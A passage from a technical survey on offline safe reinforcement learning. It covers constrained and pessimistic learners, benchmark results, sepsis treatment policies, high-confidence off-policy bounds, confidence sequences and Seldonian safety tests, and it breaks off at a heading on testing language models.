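In the two-dose example, each high dose raises the average outcome by 0.1, from 0.5 with none to 0.7 with two. Suppose the limit is an average of one high dose per patient. The best policy gives everyone two high doses if the penalty per high dose is below 0.1, and none if it is above 0.1. With $\eta = 0.04$, the penalty rises from 0 to 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, then alternates between 0.08 and 0.12 indefinitely. Each round's policy therefore gives either twice the allowed average or no high doses.

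The usual solution is to keep the policies from all rounds and pick one at random for each patient. In the long run, half the patients get two high doses and half get none, with an average outcome of 0.6. The average of one dose meets the budget exactly, but half the patients get twice the budgeted amount.

### An evaluator in every round

For step 2, Le and colleagues run fitted Q-evaluation in every round, once for the main objective and once for each kind of cost. For step 1, they use fitted Q-iteration, a similar method whose regression target assumes the best action is taken in the next state. Both steps use the same records, so the evaluation is not a held-out check.

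The procedure is set up as a game in which one player picks policies and the other picks the Lagrange multipliers on the cost limits, which can sum to at most $\Lambda$. It stops when neither player could improve $L$ by more than a tolerance $\omega$, and returns the random mixture of policies. A user who wants a single policy can take the one with the best estimates, which in the two-dose example is the policy that gives no high doses.

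The first test was a walk across a simulated 8-by-8 grid with holes in it. The recorded data were 5,000 walks by a policy that followed the shortest path with some random moves added. The limit on the chance of falling into a hole was 10%, about three-quarters of the recorded rate. The learned policy stayed within this limit and reached the goal more often than the recorded policy.

The second test was a racing game with about 1,500 recorded drives and limits on braking and on distance from the centre of the lane. The mixture broke the braking limit in several early rounds and then met both limits. Le and colleagues also gave the resulting penalty weights to a different learning algorithm, which did well on the main objective but did not keep acceptably to the limits, so weights that suit one algorithm may not suit another.

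They prove a bound on the cost of the returned policy. Leaving out a term that vanishes with enough regressions, it is, with high probability,

$$J_c(\hat\pi) \le B + \frac{2(\bar V + \omega)}{\Lambda} + \frac{\sqrt{\gamma}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\sqrt{\beta}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a regression error that shrinks with more data and $\beta$ measures coverage. The guarantee is therefore only approximate, and the slack can be large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction in front of $\sqrt{\beta}\,\epsilon$ is about 1,000. The quantity $\bar V$ includes $\Lambda$ times the largest cost of a single step, so the second term is never less than twice that cost. For the grid, where a fall costs 1, the theorem as written only limits the probability of falling to something above 2. The policy did far better in the test than the theorem promises.

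The coverage condition is also hard to meet, because $\beta$ must be finite for every series of policies the learner might consider, whereas evaluating one candidate only requires data that cover what that candidate does. The random moves in the grid records help meet this condition, but hospitals don't add random treatments to make their records more informative.

Constrained Policy Optimization, an influential method from 2017, also trains a policy under a cost limit. It collects fresh data from each new version of the policy, so it can't be applied directly to patient records. It can run in a simulator built from records, but errors in the simulator then lead to errors in the estimated cost.

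### Why learners drift away from the records

Suppose $f(s,a)$ is the fitted prediction of future cost and $J_f(\pi)$ is the total cost it implies for a candidate. An identity in Jiang and Xie, stated there for rewards, gives the error exactly:

$$J_f(\pi) - J_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\Big[f(s,a) - c(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,f(s',\pi)\Big].$$

The bracketed term is the inconsistency between one prediction and the next. Regression makes it small on average over the recorded steps, but the error depends on its average over the steps the candidate policy would take. If the candidate policy takes steps that the records don't cover, regression doesn't keep the term small there.

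Learners tend to favour actions whose harm they underestimate. A program that learns by trial and error would eventually take such an action, observe the harm and correct its prediction, but a program trained only on recorded data can't do this, so its prediction stays wrong.

The Lagrangian method can make this worse. Suppose the fitted function puts the cost of a high dose at half its true value. Giving everyone two high doses then appears to cost 1, exactly the budget, when the true cost is 2. The Lagrange multiplier therefore never rises above zero, and the learner maximises reward as if there were no limit.

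### How often the learned policies keep to the budget

Researchers can measure this with DSRL, a standard benchmark. For *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) collected more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks in which robots move about or cars drive in traffic. An algorithm learns from these trajectories, and the benchmark then runs the finished policy in the simulator to measure its real cost. The table gives average costs as multiples of the budget, with average reward in brackets, for the 23 tasks in their main comparison.

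| Method | SafetyGymnasium (15 tasks) | BulletSafetyGym (5) | MetaDrive (3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitate all trajectories | 2.30 (0.34) | 3.35 (0.57) | 2.09 (0.49) |
| Imitate only those within budget | 0.60 (0.27) | 0.84 (0.48) | 1.20 (0.20) |
| BCQ-Lag, a Lagrangian learner | 2.88 (0.41) | 3.70 (0.70) | 1.01 (0.51) |
| CPQ, which penalises unfamiliar actions | 3.15 (0.36) | 1.03 (0.17) | 0.05 (−0.06) |
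| CDT, a sequence model with a cost target | 1.01 (0.48) | 1.08 (0.66) | 0.59 (0.34) |

In the first two groups, the Lagrangian learner did more harm than plain imitation of all the records, even though only the Lagrangian learner had a budget. CPQ's cost was 12.5 times the budget on one navigation task, but in MetaDrive it had almost no cost and did no useful driving. Liu and colleagues blame inaccurate cost estimates. The policy takes risks when the estimates are too low and does very little when they are too high. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) adds that BCQ-Lag's multiplier is hard to tune because optimising reward and cost together makes training unstable.

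These records are also easier to learn from than a hospital's. Liu and colleagues produced them with policies trained under many different cost limits, then removed some similar trajectories to keep the data varied. When they relabelled some high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward, CPQ's reward fell sharply and its cost rose on some tasks. Mistakes in a patient's chart could mislead a learning algorithm in the same way.

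### Pessimistic estimates

One remedy is to assume the worst where the estimates are uncertain. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes FOCAL, a method that trains two networks to predict harm and uses the higher prediction. It also trains two to predict reward and uses the lower. When FOCAL looks for the safest action in a state, it considers only actions that the records contain, because a search over all possible actions would find those whose harm the networks underestimate.

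FOCAL trains a policy without tuning a weight that trades reward against cost. It estimates whether any policy could avoid all future violations from a given state. If one could, training raises the predicted reward. Otherwise, it lowers the predicted harm. In both cases, a penalty keeps the policy's actions close to the recorded ones.

FOCAL's average cost was within the limit on each of 26 DSRL tasks, while BCQ-Lag's was between 7 and 13 times the limit in the three task groups. But each result is an average over three training runs with 20 test episodes each. On the task CarGoal2, the mean cost was 0.65 of the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.10 between runs. With three runs, this is only possible if one had a cost of about 1.9 times the limit and the other two had almost none. A hospital that deployed one of these policies could therefore get the one that exceeds the limit.

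Keswani and colleagues prove a limit on how far their training target can move from the recorded action, but the limit doesn't apply to the actions the finished policy generates. Two networks trained on the same records can also both give estimates that are too low, so taking the higher one doesn't always prevent an underestimate.

Adding a constant margin to the cost isn't reliable either. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) tested this with learners that could explore a simulator, and a margin of 5 led to more frequent violations than a margin of 3.

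### Keeping the patient's condition within the records too

A policy penalized for unfamiliar actions can still lead to states that are missing from the data. Each dose may be one that clinicians often give to such a patient, yet a long series of them can put her in a condition that no recorded patient was in. In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) address this with a "guardian" that limits states and actions together.

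The guardian is a boundary around the recorded pairs of state and action. In the theory it is the smallest region of a certain polynomial form that leaves out at most a chosen share of the records. Every step outside the region then counts as a cost with its own budget, alongside the clinical ones:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{outside}}(\pi) \le B_{\text{outside}}, \quad J_{c_j}(\pi) \le B_j \ \text{ for each } j.$$

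The clinical costs are still necessary, because a harmful treatment can be common in the records.

Yan and colleagues trained a sepsis treatment policy on records of 18,923 intensive care stays. The policy chooses fluids and vasopressors every four hours, with limits on how often blood oxygen falls below 92% or urine output falls below 0.5 mL per kg per hour. They built a simulator that predicts a patient's next state from similar recorded cases, and trained the policy in it using Constrained Policy Optimization.

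Adding the guardian raised the policy's average simulated return from 7.7 to 111, compared with 73.5 for standard care. The policy had almost never chosen doses close to the clinicians' before the guardian was added, but afterward 55% of its decisions matched theirs. The clinical limits alone therefore did not keep the policy within the range where the simulator was reliable.

The main result is an estimated mortality of 1.38%, compared with 6.32% for standard care. That relative risk of 0.22 would be a surprisingly large effect for better dosing of existing drugs, since randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a relative risk of 0.95. The estimate comes from a simulator of the same kind as the one used in training, built from the same database, so it is weak evidence about real patients. A higher return also doesn't always come with lower estimated mortality. Adding the guardian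 to conservative Q-learning, which lowers the predicted value of unfamiliar actions, raised the average return from 93 to 110 but also raised estimated mortality from 4.9% to 5.5%.

The paper proves that, with high probability, the policy stays within the region covered by the data. As printed, the theorem requires surprisingly few records. With a 5% failure probability and a gap of 0.01 between its two coverage levels, 13 recorded steps would be enough to map a region with 15 dimensions. The proof also does not directly apply to the experiments, which replace the polynomial boundary with a density estimate.

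A second theorem is more useful in principle. It shows that the policy meets the real limits if training uses tighter ones, with a margin at least as large as the simulator's possible error. But that error shrinks very slowly when a patient's state has 13 variables, and nobody has measured it for this simulator.

### Certifying the records before training

Imitating only the trajectories within the cost limit did well in the benchmark, but it requires knowing the cost of every trajectory. The method in *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) needs much less information. It scores trajectories for safety, keeps the highest-scoring ones, checks the selection with 200 yes-or-no labels, and trains a policy to imitate what remains.

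The scores come from comparisons. A labeller sees two short clips and marks the safer one. From many such pairs the method learns a safety value $V(s)$ for each state, with the model

$$\Pr(\text{clip 1 is safer}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_1 - V_2)}},$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the sums of $V$ over the states in each clip. A trajectory's score is the average of $V$ over its states.

Next, the labeller marks whether each of 200 trajectories, drawn at random from the records, exceeded its cost budget. The method starts with the strictest selection, the top 15% by score, and tests whether more than a share $\alpha = 25\%$ of it could be unsafe. The test computes the probability of seeing so few unsafe labels if the true share were just over 25%. If that probability is at most $\delta = 0.1$, the selection passes and the method tries a larger one. It stops at the first failure and certifies the last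 selection that passed. If the strictest selection fails, the method returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

About 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories will fall in the top 15%, and the test passes if at most 4 of those 30 are unsafe. A selection in which 10% of trajectories are truly unsafe passes about 82% of the time. A selection with 20% unsafe still meets the target but passes only about a quarter of the time, so failing the test does not mean that a selection misses the target.

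The method guarantees that it will certify a selection with more than 25% unsafe trajectories in at most 10% ($\delta$) of repeated draws of the labels. In Haroon and Fleming's checks with 2,000 fresh draws per setting, the worst rate was 7.8%. The chance that an issued certificate is wrong can be higher. On the Ant task, the method certified in fewer than 1% of draws, and every certificate was wrong. To bound this chance, they suggest dividing $\delta$ by the estimated chance of certification. If the method certifies half the time, a given certificate could be wrong with probability up to 20%.

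The evaluation covered fifteen DSRL tasks, with five training runs each. The average cost was within budget on twelve tasks. The method certified the selection on four of these, but did not certify it on the other eight or on the three tasks that were over budget. The table gives average costs for the four certified tasks, the three over budget, and two of the eight.

| Task | Budget | Imitating all records | After selection | Certified |
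| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 106 | 3 | yes |
| Walker2d | 20 | 10 | 1 | yes |
| CarGoal1 | 25 | 22.4 | 7.9 | yes |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 36.9 | 8.7 | yes |
| Hopper | 20 | 131 | 3 | no |
| PointButton1 | 25 | 50.9 | 14.3 | no |
| Swimmer | 20 | 92 | 59 | no |
| PointButton2 | 25 | 66.6 | 28.4 | no |
| PointCircle2 | 25 | 158.8 | 87.2 | no |

On Walker2d and CarGoal1, imitating all the records would have met the budget, so selection was needed on only two of the four certified tasks. Selection also lowered the reward, which fell from 17.5 to 7.2 on PointGoal1, even though on certified tasks the method imitates only the better-rewarded half of the selected records.

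The certificate applies to the training set, not to the policy trained on it. The clearest example is Swimmer, where only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, well under the 25% target, but the policy that imitated them incurred almost three times the budgeted cost. On PointButton2 and PointCircle2, policies exceeded the budget even when they imitated only trajectories within it. An imitating policy makes small mistakes, which can lead it to states that the safe trajectories don't cover.

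Selecting whole trajectories seems to matter. When Haroon and Fleming instead gave more weight to individual safe steps, the policies for HalfCheetah and Ant reached costs of 235 and 169 against a budget of 20, even though they used the exact cost of every step. Avoiding a hazard often takes a series of actions, and weighting the steps separately breaks up the series. Without the comparisons between clips, a classifier trained on 200 yes-or-no labels kept eleven tasks within budget, only one fewer than with them, but this left no labels for checking the selection.

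Other learners can also use the certified records. CDT had gone over budget on eight navigation tasks regardless of its cost target. After retraining on selections from the four certified tasks, it stayed within budget in all 36 runs. When the selections could contain up to 40% unsafe trajectories, it went over budget with at least one selection on every navigation task, probably because it aims for high returns, which unsafe trajectories often have.

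A hospital could manage the chart review needed for 200 judgements about whether a patient's stay exceeded a limit on harm. But Haroon and Fleming generated all their labels from the simulator's costs, so they did not test the effect of clinicians' disagreements and mistakes.

### When the budget holds only in the estimate

The benchmark results are informative because the researchers could run each finished policy and count the violations. Haroon and Fleming bound the share of episodes over budget, pooled across the fifteen tasks, at 22.4% for their method and 62.7% for imitation of all the records. Such bounds require many episodes under the new policy, which a hospital cannot collect before deciding to use the policy on patients. Until then, the hospital can only estimate the cost, often from the same records and fitted functions used to train the policy.

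Training under a cost limit also tends to produce a policy whose estimated cost is close to the limit, because allowing more cost usually makes more reward possible. If the estimated cost equals the limit and the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the true cost exceeds the limit about half the time. The probability is higher if the learner has favoured policies whose costs happened to be underestimated.

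## From an estimate to a guaranteed lower bound

High-confidence off-policy evaluation replaces the estimate with a lower bound computed from the records. The candidate's true value exceeds this bound with probability at least $1-\delta$. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) proposed the method for problems such as online advertising, where a bad policy costs money.

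Ordinary importance sampling gives weighted returns $X_i = w_i G_i$, with the returns $G_i$ scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each $X_i$ has expected value $J(\pi)$, so any inequality that limits how far an average of independent numbers can be from its expected value gives a bound on the policy's value.

### Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds

Hoeffding's inequality is the simplest. If no $X_i$ can exceed $b$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

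$$J(\pi) \ge \bar X - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose the hospital in the two-dose example wants a margin of 0.05 between estimate and bound, with $\delta = 0.05$. If it could treat patients with the candidate policy, every weight would be 1, so $b$ would be 1 and about 600 patients would be enough. In the clinicians' records, a patient with two high doses has weight 16, so $b$ is 16 and the hospital needs $16^2$ times as many records, about 153,000. With only 1,000 records and an estimate of 0.66, the bound is 0.04, too low to show that the candidate policy improves on the clinicians' average of 0.54. Each further decision multiplies $b$ by 4 and the required number of records by 16, so ten decisions would require about 660 trillion records.

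Hoeffding's bound is this loose because it allows for huge values being common. Bernstein-type bounds use the variance instead. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) gives the general rule that Hoeffding-type bounds depend on the largest possible weight and Bernstein-type bounds on the mean squared weight. Jiang and Xie explain that this helps so much here because weights are never negative and average 1, so their mean square cannot exceed the largest weight. In the two-dose example, the mean square is 10.56, whereas the square of the largest weight is 256.

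The true variance is unknown, so Thomas and colleagues use a version due to Maurer and Pontil that replaces it with the sample variance $V$:

$$J(\pi) \ge \bar X - \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The range $b$ still appears, but it is divided by $n$ rather than $\sqrt{n}$. For simplicity, suppose each patient has exactly the average outcome for the doses received. The variance is then about 4.7, the lower bound from 1,000 records rises to 0.34, and a margin of 0.05 needs about 19,000 records.

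### Capping the largest weights

With more decisions, even the last term of that formula is too large. Thomas and colleagues show this on mountain car, a standard test problem in which a program drives an underpowered car out of a valley. With 20 decisions per trajectory, a weighted return could in theory exceed a billion. The largest weighted return among 100,000 recorded trajectories was about 316, and the average was 0.191.

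| Method | 95% lower bound |
| --- | --- |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein with capped returns | 0.154 |

Since the true value lies between 0 and 1, the first two bounds are uninformative. Anderson's inequality, from 1969, depends on the largest observed value instead of the largest possible one, but it requires all the trajectories to come from a single behaviour policy.

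The last row is the paper's own contribution. It replaces each weighted return with $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$ for some cap $c$. Cutting the largest values down can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the mean of the $Y_i$ is also a lower bound on $J(\pi)$:

$$J(\pi) \ge \bar Y - \sqrt{\frac{2V_Y\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The cap must be low enough to keep the last term small without discarding much of the return. On the mountain car problem, the best cap was around 100. The proof requires that the cap not depend on the data used to compute the bound, so Thomas and colleagues choose it using a twentieth of the trajectories and compute the bound on the rest.

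Capping can't supply information that the records lack, however. In the two-dose example there is little to cap, so the bound rises only from 0.34 to about 0.37. Now suppose there are ten decisions and every patient has a perfect outcome whatever the doses. The candidate's true value is then 1, but the capped bound from 1,000 records would typically be about 0.015, which is correct but too loose to base a decision on.

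The bound also stays valid if the records lack a treatment that the candidate would give, because importance sampling then makes the estimate too low. This requires returns that cannot be negative. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that negative rewards must first be shifted and rescaled using a known lower limit on the return. It calls the resulting bound "a safety certificate, not a symmetric standard error".

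The hospital also needs an upper bound on harm, and here the same property is dangerous because importance sampling would count a treatment missing from the records as harmless. The hospital can instead scale harm to between 0 and 1, find a lower bound for one minus the harm, and subtract that bound from one. Missing treatments then count as maximally harmful. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, call this mirroring and trace its use in off-policy evaluation to the 2015 paper.

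The second experiment of 2015 shows roughly how much data a realistic problem requires. Thomas and colleagues fitted a simulator to visits to a large company's website, where a program chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per user. The existing policy earned 0.0765 clicks per user and the candidate earned 0.086. The capped bound needed 2 million trajectories to show an improvement, where it was only 0.077, and it reached 0.0803 with 5 million. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect 2 million trajectories fairly quickly. But 2 million is more than a hundred times the number of sepsis patients in the data behind ICU-Sepsis, and the exact probability of each of the advertising program's choices was also known.

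### Bounds that need large samples

In a companion paper, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, use two approximate bounds that need far less data. The first comes from Student's t-test:

$$\bar X - t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $s$ is the sample standard deviation and $t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$ comes from a standard table (about 1.65 for large $n$ and $\delta = 0.05$). It assumes that the average of the weighted returns follows a normal distribution. The central limit theorem makes this nearly true for large samples, but how large depends on how uneven the weights are.

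The second is the bootstrap. It draws $n$ trajectories from the records with replacement, computes the estimate, and repeats this, typically 2,000 times. In the simplest version, the 95% lower bound is the 5th percentile of these estimates. Thomas and colleagues use a version called BCa, which corrects for bias and skew. The bootstrap assumes that the records are representative of the population, and resampling cannot produce a trajectory that the records lack.

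For the two-dose example, with a weighted average of 0.66 and the same simplified outcomes as before, the bounds compare as follows.

| Bound | Value from 1,000 records | Records for a margin of 0.05 | Holds for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding | 0.04 | 153,000 | any sample size |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.34 | 19,000 | any sample size |
| Student's t | 0.55 | 5,100 | large samples |

Only the t bound exceeds the clinicians' 0.54, and by a small margin, so the choice of bound can determine whether the candidate appears to outperform them.

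Thomas and colleagues checked the error rates on samples of 20 to 2,000 draws from a gamma distribution with shape 2, with 100,000 repetitions. The capped bound was never wrong, so it was far more cautious than the allowed 5% error rate required. The t bound's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% in large ones, while BCa's stayed near 5% at every sample size. This gamma distribution is only moderately skewed, while importance weights over many decisions are much more skewed.

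The t bound is cautious here because samples that miss the rare large values give low estimates. Without mirroring, those same samples can make an upper bound on harm too low. Suppose the true average number of high doses under the candidate is 1.6, and the hospital wants an upper bound on it from 50 records. There is a 13% chance that none of the 50 patients had two high doses, in which case the t-test's 95% upper bound would be about 0.45.

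Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "safe" if its guarantee depends only on their assumptions about the decision process, and "semi-safe" if it also depends on a reasonable but false assumption, as the t-test and the bootstrap do. When they used the bounds to decide whether to accept a new policy on the mountain car, the capped bound allowed an improvement with 900 trajectories, or 400 with a more careful search for candidates, while the BCa bootstrap allowed one with as few as 50. The share of runs that accepted a policy worse than the baseline was below 0.6% on the mountain car and zero on a small grid and an advertising problem. These low rates are encouraging, but many of the candidates were real improvements, so accepting them could not be an error.

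*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argues for approximate bounds in robotics, where exact bounds would require more data than is practical to collect. Hospitals have the same shortage of data, but a wrong bound would do more harm there.

### Deciding when a policy is ready

Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, compute such a bound repeatedly during training to decide when the policy is good enough to replace the existing controller. In each round they

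1. request a new batch of trajectories from the existing controller;
2. add part of the batch to the training data and train the policy further;
3. compute a 95% bootstrap lower bound for the policy on the rest of the batch;
4. stop if the bound exceeds the existing controller's average return, and otherwise start another round.

On the mountain car task, each batch had 300 trajectories, with 20 for training and 280 for computing the bound. The existing controller was a partly trained program that chose actions at random 30% of the time. For a policy trained with Double DQN, a standard learning algorithm, bounds from a learned model and from a weighted doubly robust estimator detected an improvement in the fourth round, after 1,200 trajectories. Only 80 of those were used for training, and the other 1,120 were used to show that the policy was better. Bounds from weighted importance sampling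 did not detect the improvement within ten rounds, although the policy was better.

*Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning* (Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor, 2024) extends the work to a pendulum with continuous controls, using batches of 500 with 400 for the bound, and finds the same pattern. For Double DQN's policies on the mountain car, the importance-sampling bound differed from the true value by an average of 49 points of return, compared with 8 for the model-based bound and 6 for the doubly robust one. The importance-sampling bound came closest for policies that only imitated the existing controller, where the importance weights stay near 1.

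With 200 trajectories per bound, most of the bounds exceeded the true value in no more than the allowed 5% of runs, and two did so slightly more often. But each rate comes from only 40 runs. A method with a true error rate of 10% would make two or fewer errors in 40 runs about 22% of the time, so the experiment can't reliably distinguish a 5% error rate from a 10% one.

The 5% also applies to each round separately. Fresh test data keep one round from biasing the next, but ten rounds still give ten chances of a false pass. If the policy were never better than the existing controller and each round had a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false pass would be about 40%. Abdelwahed and colleagues advise applying the guarantee only to the last round, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the rounds end when a bound comes out high. A simple remedy is to divide $\delta$ by the maximum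 number of rounds, which widens the margins.

They had no fresh data for their medical example, so they trained a sepsis policy on 70% of the records of 19,418 intensive care patients and checked it 20 times on the same remaining 30%, which they acknowledge weakens the guarantee. The doubly robust lower bound eventually exceeded the clinicians' average return, but the importance-sampling and model-based bounds did not. The model-based bound had worked well for the car and the pendulum, but failed here because the model could not predict 38 patient variables and the time of death well enough. A hospital's decision would therefore have depended on which estimator it used, and the policy's true value was not available to check that decision against.

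### Looking at the data more than once

Repeated checks are a problem even for a single, unchanging policy. A 95% confidence interval has its 95% guarantee only if the sample size is fixed in advance. If the bound falls just short of the baseline after 1,000 patient records, and evaluators then collect another 500 and recompute it, the sample size depends on the first result. With ten equally spaced checks as normally distributed data accumulate, an ordinary 95% interval misses the true value at least once about 19% of the time.

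A confidence sequence avoids this. It is a series of intervals $[L_t, U_t]$, one for each sample size $t$, with

$$\Pr\big(J(\pi) \in [L_t, U_t] \text{ for every } t\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Unlike an ordinary interval, which satisfies the condition at each $t$ separately, a confidence sequence satisfies it at all $t$ simultaneously, so analysts may check the data as often as they like and stop at any time.

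Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, explain the construction as a series of bets. A gambler who doubts that the policy's value is $v$ starts with a fortune of 1. In the simplest version, the fortune after $t$ records is

$$K_t(v) = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1 + \lambda_i\,(w_i G_i - v)\big),$$

where the gambler sets each stake $\lambda_i$ before seeing record $i$, small enough that the fortune cannot become negative. If $v$ is the true value, every bet is fair. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the fortune ever reaches $1/\delta$ to at most $\delta$. The confidence sequence consists of the values of $v$ against which the gambler has not yet become that rich. Poor stakes make the intervals wide but never invalid.

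In the two-dose example, the gambler might bet that the candidate's value is above the clinicians' 0.54, with $\lambda = 0.03$. A patient with two high doses multiplies the fortune by 1.32, a patient with one by 1.002, and a patient with none by 0.985. At the average rate of growth, the fortune passes 20, the threshold for $\delta = 0.05$, after roughly 1,600 patients, though this number varies a great deal. The empirical Bernstein bound would need about 4,400 patients to rule out 0.54, and it would be valid only if the data were checked once.

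Karampatziakis and colleagues use the method for what they call gated deployment. The existing policy keeps making the decisions while analysts track a confidence sequence for the difference between the two policies, and the candidate takes over only once the whole interval is above zero. They tested this on handwritten digit recognition, with a candidate whose accuracy was about 17 percentage points higher. At 99% confidence, the switch came after 657 logged decisions, compared with 440 for a live comparison in which the candidate made half the decisions. The 217 extra decisions are a modest delay, given that the untested candidate made no decisions before the switch.

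Waudby-Smith and colleagues extend the method to records whose behaviour policy changes as data arrive. Their intervals can be computed without knowing the largest weight in advance. This matters when a few cases are unusual, as in their hypothetical trial that gives most people a new treatment with probability 1/5 but a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Most weights for the new treatment are 5, but the largest is 1,000, so a bound that depends on the largest would be far too wide. In their simulations, fixed-sample versions of their intervals were also much tighter than the capped bound of 2015.

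Both papers address problems with one decision per case. The betting argument also works if a whole trajectory counts as one bet, but each weight is then a product over all the decisions in the trajectory, so the variance can grow rapidly with its length. A confidence sequence covers one policy, so it does not extend to the series of newly trained policies in Radi and colleagues' loop. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses these sequences to search for the best of several policies as the data come in.

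### What δ does not cover

The failure probability $\delta$ accounts only for bad luck in which records were drawn. Thomas and colleagues stress that "a policy is safe" expresses a belief based on the data, not a property of the policy. Nor is $\delta$ the probability that an accepted policy is bad. Suppose only one candidate in twenty is better than current practice, and the test passes all of those and 5% of the others. About half of the policies that pass are then no better than current practice.

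The guarantee depends on the assumptions behind the weights. Suppose the analysts estimate the clinicians' chance of giving a high dose as 0.18 when it is really 0.2. Ordinary importance sampling then converges to 0.78 for a candidate whose true value is 0.66. As records are added, the margin of error shrinks around the wrong value, and with enough records the nominal 95% lower bound is almost always above the true value. Unrecorded reasons for treatment can cause the same problem, and they cannot be detected from the calculation.

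The probability $\delta$ also doesn't cover changes in the patients, the staff or the disease after the records end. Thomas and colleagues state that their guarantees are only approximate if the process changes, and that advertisers often retrain their policies every day for this reason. In a simulation by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, a confidence sequence built for a constant value failed to contain the average value after an abrupt change at the thousandth observation. Their other sequences track the average value up to the present, but that average doesn't predict a policy's value for next month's patients.

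Finally, $\delta$ does not measure the risk to an individual patient, because the bounds apply to the average outcome over everyone the policy would treat. Even the intervals of Mandyam and colleagues for a given starting state apply to the average over all patients in that state. A lower bound of 0.62 is compatible with an outcome of 0.62 for every patient, or with perfect outcomes for 62% of patients and the worst possible outcome for the rest. Distinguishing these cases requires bounds on the tail of the outcome distribution.

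## Tests that accept, refuse or fall back to current practice

A bound on a candidate's value or harm becomes a safety test once the hospital has decided what to do with the answer: release the candidate if the bound is good enough, and otherwise keep current practice. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, call learning algorithms with this kind of guarantee Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure of harm $g$, for which any value above zero is unacceptable, and a failure probability $\delta$. The algorithm $\mathcal{A}$, given records $D$, must satisfy

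$$\Pr\big(g(\mathcal{A}(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

This requirement applies to the algorithm rather than to any one policy. The user only has to recognise harm in a record, while the algorithm's designer has to ensure that the guarantee holds.

### The procedure

The usual way to meet the requirement has four steps:

1. Split the records into two parts, $D_c$ and $D_s$.
2. Use $D_c$ to choose a single candidate $\pi_c$.
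3. Use $D_s$ to compute an upper bound $U$ on $g(\pi_c)$ that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.
4. If $U \le 0$, return $\pi_c$. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

An unacceptable candidate can pass only if $U \le 0$ while $g(\pi_c) > 0$, which means the bound was wrong. This happens with probability at most $\delta$. The argument holds no matter how step 2 chooses the candidate, so the training method needs no guarantee of its own. If there are several kinds of harm, each gets its own bound and a share of $\delta$.

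Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The policy sets the insulin dose before each meal, each record covers one day, and harm is the prevalence of dangerously low blood sugar. $g$ is the candidate's expected harm minus that of the existing treatment. A standard learning algorithm often returned policies that made this more common, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never returned such a policy in 200 trials, so its failure rate is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. It could improve the treatment with three to six months of data.

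### Why the test needs its own records

Suppose 20 candidates are no better than the baseline, and each has a 5% chance of passing an independent test. The chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A learning algorithm compares far more than 20 policies during training. With the split, it makes all those comparisons on $D_c$ and tests only one policy on $D_s$, so there is one chance of a false pass.

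The alternative is to test all 20 on the same records and divide $\delta$ by 20, a Bonferroni correction. With a bound based on the normal distribution, keeping the same margin then requires about three times as many records.

Splitting the records also has a drawback, because it leaves fewer for the test. In the two-dose example, the t-test's lower bound from 1,000 records was 0.55, just above the clinicians' 0.54. If the hospital uses 400 of those records to choose the candidate, the bound from the other 600 is typically about 0.51 and the candidate fails, although its true value is 0.66. Because the number of patients who had two high doses varies by chance, the candidate would pass about half the time with 1,000 test records and a little over a third of the time with 600.

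The search for a policy can take into account the test that follows. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) describes a search that uses the training records to predict which policies would pass. It picks the one with the best predicted performance among those. If no policy is predicted to pass, it submits the one with the highest predicted lower bound on performance.

An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" meets the Seldonian requirement, since a refusal has $g = 0$ by convention. But it is useless, and patients who would have done better under the candidate policy lose that benefit. A low rate of bad releases therefore means little unless we also know how often the algorithm releases a policy.

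### A test for language models

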